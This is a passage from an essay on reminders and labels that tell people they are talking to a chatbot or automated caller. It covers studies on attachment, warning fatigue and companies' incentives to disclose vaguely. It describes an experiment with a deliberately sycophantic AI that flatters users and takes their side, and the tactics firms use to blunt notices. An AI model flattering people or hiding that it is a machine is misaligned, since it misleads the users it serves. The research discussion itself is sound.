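### Reminders during a conversation

Supporters of reminders hope that users who keep in mind that the voice belongs to a machine will become less attached to it and harder to manipulate. Reminder laws in New York and California are based on the same idea.

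In a February 2026 opinion paper, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that the evidence doesn't support this hope. One reason, summarised in UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, is that several studies have found that people in relationships with chatbots become strongly attached even though they know what they are talking to. Everyone in the four-week trial, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, also knew they were using ChatGPT, including those who became most dependent on it.

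Laestadius and Campos-Castillo add that people confide in chatbots partly because a machine won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to make people feel closer, so a reminder that the listener isn't human could strengthen the attachment it is supposed to weaken. The first claim has some support from the telephone survey described earlier, in which people admitted more drug use to an automated system than to a human interviewer. But people who already confide in a chatbot for this reason may not confide more when reminded that it is a machine.

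Laestadius and Campos-Castillo also worry that reminders could hurt people and, in the most extreme cases, contribute to suicidal thoughts. Some users find comfort in a chatbot but are sad that it isn't human, which researchers have called a "bittersweet paradox". A reminder during a lonely evening could make such a person feel more alone.

These objections are in some tension. If a reminder changes little because people already know they are talking to a machine, it's less obvious why it would upset them. The distinction between knowing something and thinking about it resolves this. A woman may know all along that the voice is a machine, stop thinking about it while she talks, and feel the loss when a reminder succeeds in bringing it back to mind.

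Users already know what a chatbot is, so reminders can't work by giving them information. Reminders might still reduce attachment by drawing users' attention back to what they know. A trial that randomly assigns people to receive reminders or not could test whether this happens and whether the benefit is worth the distress. Laestadius calls finding the best way to remind people "a critical research priority", and Michigan State University (2026) reports that the two researchers also want to identify the best wording.

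Laestadius and Campos-Castillo suggest that reminders may do less harm in less emotional conversations, and that systems should sometimes pause them. This is hard to reconcile with the European Commission's guidelines, under which reminders are most necessary for AI companions and people in distress. A system could remind a user before she begins to talk about something painful, or after she has finished, but it would have to predict how the conversation would develop.

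### Labels that change little

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a constant text reminder in an experiment where 2,610 people discussed a real conflict in their lives with a sycophantic AI, one that tends to flatter users and take their side. A banner above the chat disclosed that the system was an AI, warned that it was sycophantic, or gave that warning and explained how sycophancy could affect the user. A control group saw no label.

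The banner that only disclosed that the system was an AI had no detectable effect on how people perceived the system. All the differences from the control group were below 0.08 of a standard deviation, though a study of this size could miss somewhat larger ones. The more specific warnings made the AI seem less objective, and the strongest one lowered the perceived quality of its answers by 0.14 of a standard deviation. People still felt just as understood and cared for, and the labels had little effect on how much the AI's advice influenced them.

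The basic label probably told most participants nothing new, since they were chatting with an AI system in an experiment. Luo and colleagues' customers learned the same fact in a phone call where they would otherwise have assumed that a person was speaking, and most of those who would have bought no longer did. A label can thus have a large effect when it corrects a false belief, but almost none when people already know what it says. The comparison can't establish this because the tasks and media differ, but it fits the difference between the man on the phone and the woman in her kitchen.

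The stronger labels also show that changing what people think of a machine may not change what they do. Someone can agree that an AI flatters its users and still be convinced when it takes her side against her sister. A warning might be more useful if it gave her something to do, such as retelling the quarrel from her sister's point of view.

### Notices that people stop hearing

According to *The Transparency Trap* (2026), which draws on earlier research, a warning works only if people notice it, understand it and then respond to it. Repetition can make them less likely to notice it. AI systems often attach the same disclaimer to every answer, whatever the risk, and people come to treat it as background text.

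*Safety Nudges* (2026), a study of warnings that appear while people use ChatGPT or Claude, cites findings that people pay less attention to repeated computer security warnings and follow them less often, and that interruptions can increase stress and effort. The study's own comparison between weeks can't isolate the effect of repetition, because participants may also have changed what they used the chatbots for or become more aware that researchers were studying risks.

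Both papers deal with written warnings. Spoken ones might hold people's attention for longer, since a voice is harder to ignore than small print, but people learn to ignore them too. Someone who has heard hundreds of times that a company may record her call can sit through the notice without taking it in. If every automated caller uses the same words to say it is a machine, people could learn to ignore that as well.

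Disclosure appears to reduce sales less among customers who have experience with AI, but the reason is unclear. These customers might hear the notice and no longer mind, or they might no longer notice it. Sales would recover in both cases, but only the first group would know they were talking to a machine. Asking customers after the call who or what had phoned them would distinguish the two groups.

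A notice that appears only when it matters should keep people's attention better than one that appears every time. A smart speaker could skip the reminder when someone asks for the weather and give a specific one before it discusses a drug dose. Automated phone calls need to open with a notice every time, because if simple calls omitted it, people would assume that any call without one came from a human.

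### The incentive to disclose badly

If disclosure cuts a company's sales by four fifths, the company has a strong reason to avoid it, or to use a notice that few people take in. In its headline on Luo's results, Temple University's Fox School (2020), where he worked, told businesses that chatbots can improve sales if they don't reveal what they are. The researchers suggested disclosing later, which protects sales partly by keeping people from using the information during the conversation.

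A law that requires notice at the start of a call rules out that remedy, but a company can still use a vague job title, have the voice rush through the notice, or surround it with friendly fillers and interjections. YunYou Freight adopted the fillers and interjections after the experiment. Xu and colleagues compared calls to 572 drivers before and after the change. Responses rose by about 7 percentage points, and apparent willingness to take a load rose by about 12. There was no control group, so other changes may have contributed, but a company would still find these figures encouraging.

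A more human voice does not necessarily undermine a disclosure. Drivers may have known that they were talking to a machine and found the warmer version easier to deal with. But a company that tracks only its response rate has no reason to find out whether they knew. It will prefer the version with the higher rate, even if that version works because people misunderstand it.

Competition also discourages clear disclosure. A lender that discloses clearly may lose customers to one whose notice is unclear, even if both would accept a clear notice that applied to everyone. If all lenders used the same wording, that disadvantage would be smaller. A regulator could also judge notices by their results, by calling back a sample of customers and asking who or what they had spoken to. If most of a company's customers wrongly said they had spoken to a person, the company would have to improve its notice.

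A notice that people understand can also leave them worse off. In the job experiment, applicants assigned to the AI received more offers than those assigned to humans, so someone who hung up on hearing "AI" may have given up a better chance of an offer. This is a reason to give people the information they need to decide whether to continue, but it doesn't justify concealing the AI. Anna AI gave applicants such information when it explained that a human would make the hiring decision.

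Offering a choice could reduce the conflict between telling people they are talking to a machine and keeping them on the call. A dental practice's automated caller could disclose what it is and ask whether a patient would like to rearrange his appointment now or have a receptionist phone him later. He would have to use the disclosure to answer, so he would be less likely to miss it than a statement that needed no reply. Most of the job applicants who had such a choice took the AI, which suggests that a company with a convenient service needn't lose many people by asking. The practice would still need enough receptionists to call back promptly, because if the wait were two weeks, nearly everyone would choose the machine, whatever they thought of it.
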